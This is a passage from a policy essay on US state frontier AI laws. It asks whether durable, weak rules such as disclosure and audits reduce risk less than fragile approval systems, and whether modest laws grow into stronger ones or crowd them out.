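However, these negotiations took place between politicians and companies before the laws applied, without an angry public involved. Anyone rating AI measures in December 2026 also knows how the negotiations ended, so only later events can properly test the ratings. The ratings would look wrong if, by the end of 2031, several states had repealed whistleblower protection while an approval system was running smoothly, or if companies had kept costly promises despite intense competition.

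### Durable rules may reduce risk the least

Most of the measures likely to survive a backlash require little of developers, partly because a company has no reason to fight a rule that never stops it from doing what it wants. For example, a developer could pass an audit under the Illinois law with a model that was "still a risky thing to have out in the world," Scott Wisor told Capitol News Illinois. Wisor is policy director of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the law.

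The penalties are also small. California's maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and 0.002% for a company with $50 billion in revenue. A developer in a close race with its competitors could treat that as a minor expense, although it would also have to consider the embarrassment of a public lawsuit.

Supporters of modest laws argue that weak rules can grow. Dunne (2026) describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set, with California contributing transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois audits. Each state could borrow existing definitions, so it had to defend only what it added. The third law was signed less than a year after the first. The federal GAAIA bill would continue in this direction, with reporting duties like California's and New York's and regular checks by independent organizations. All three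 state laws also require officials to suggest updates regularly, which at least puts the subject in front of legislators.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) stresses that New York's law harmonizes with California's instead of adding to a patchwork, but New York gave up its bar on risky releases to achieve this. Harmonizing state laws can therefore weaken a stronger law before anyone builds on the weaker one.

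The opposing argument is that weak rules reduce demand for stronger ones. In the thermostat model, people want less additional regulation once they have some. A safety law can also make the public too trusting. Gaikwad and colleagues describe a related danger, "legitimacy before protection," in their study of how governments manage their own AI systems. They warn that inventories and published plans may build trust before affected people have any binding way to challenge a decision. They have not shown that this happens, but present it as a risk that researchers should test. They also cite research on New York City's rules for bias audits, which established that companies followed a procedure but relied on other mechanisms to fix any bias.

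Companies can use a weak law to resist a stronger one. A developer facing a demand for approval before release can reply that it already publishes its plans and reports incidents. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and told state senators that aligned laws in the three states could "help create a de facto national direction of travel." Those laws could lead to stronger rules, or they could set the national standard at a level the largest companies find comfortable.

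Public demand for AI rules kept growing in Navigator Research's polls during 2026, while California's law was in force. This hardly disproves the argument that passing a law can reduce demand for stronger ones, since most people have probably never heard of California's. Legislators may be the most likely to lose interest, because they have limited time and can now tell voters that they have dealt with the issue. No study has yet compared support for stronger AI rules in states that have frontier laws with support in similar states that don't.

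The evidence for growth is somewhat better at present, because Illinois added audits and federal bills copy them. Confidence in this judgment is low because it rests on one sequence of laws, from a period when AI was becoming more unpopular every month. The sequence might have stopped at California if the public had been uninterested.

Durability alone isn't a sufficient reason to choose a weak rule. Suppose an approval system prevents 10 units of harm a year and has a 30% chance of still working after five years, while a disclosure law that never gets stronger prevents 2 units a year and has a 90% chance (all four figures are invented). After five years, the approval system prevents 3 units a year on average and the disclosure law 1.8, so the fragile measure is better. The comparison reverses if the approval system's collapse does enough lasting damage, for instance if Congress responds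 by forbidding any agency from delaying a model, as it barred regulators for decades from requiring seat-belt interlocks.

Legislators can adopt a disclosure requirement and an approval system in separate laws. If a backlash then ended the approval system, the disclosure law would have a better chance of staying in force, and its reports would give officials some of the evidence they would need to try again.
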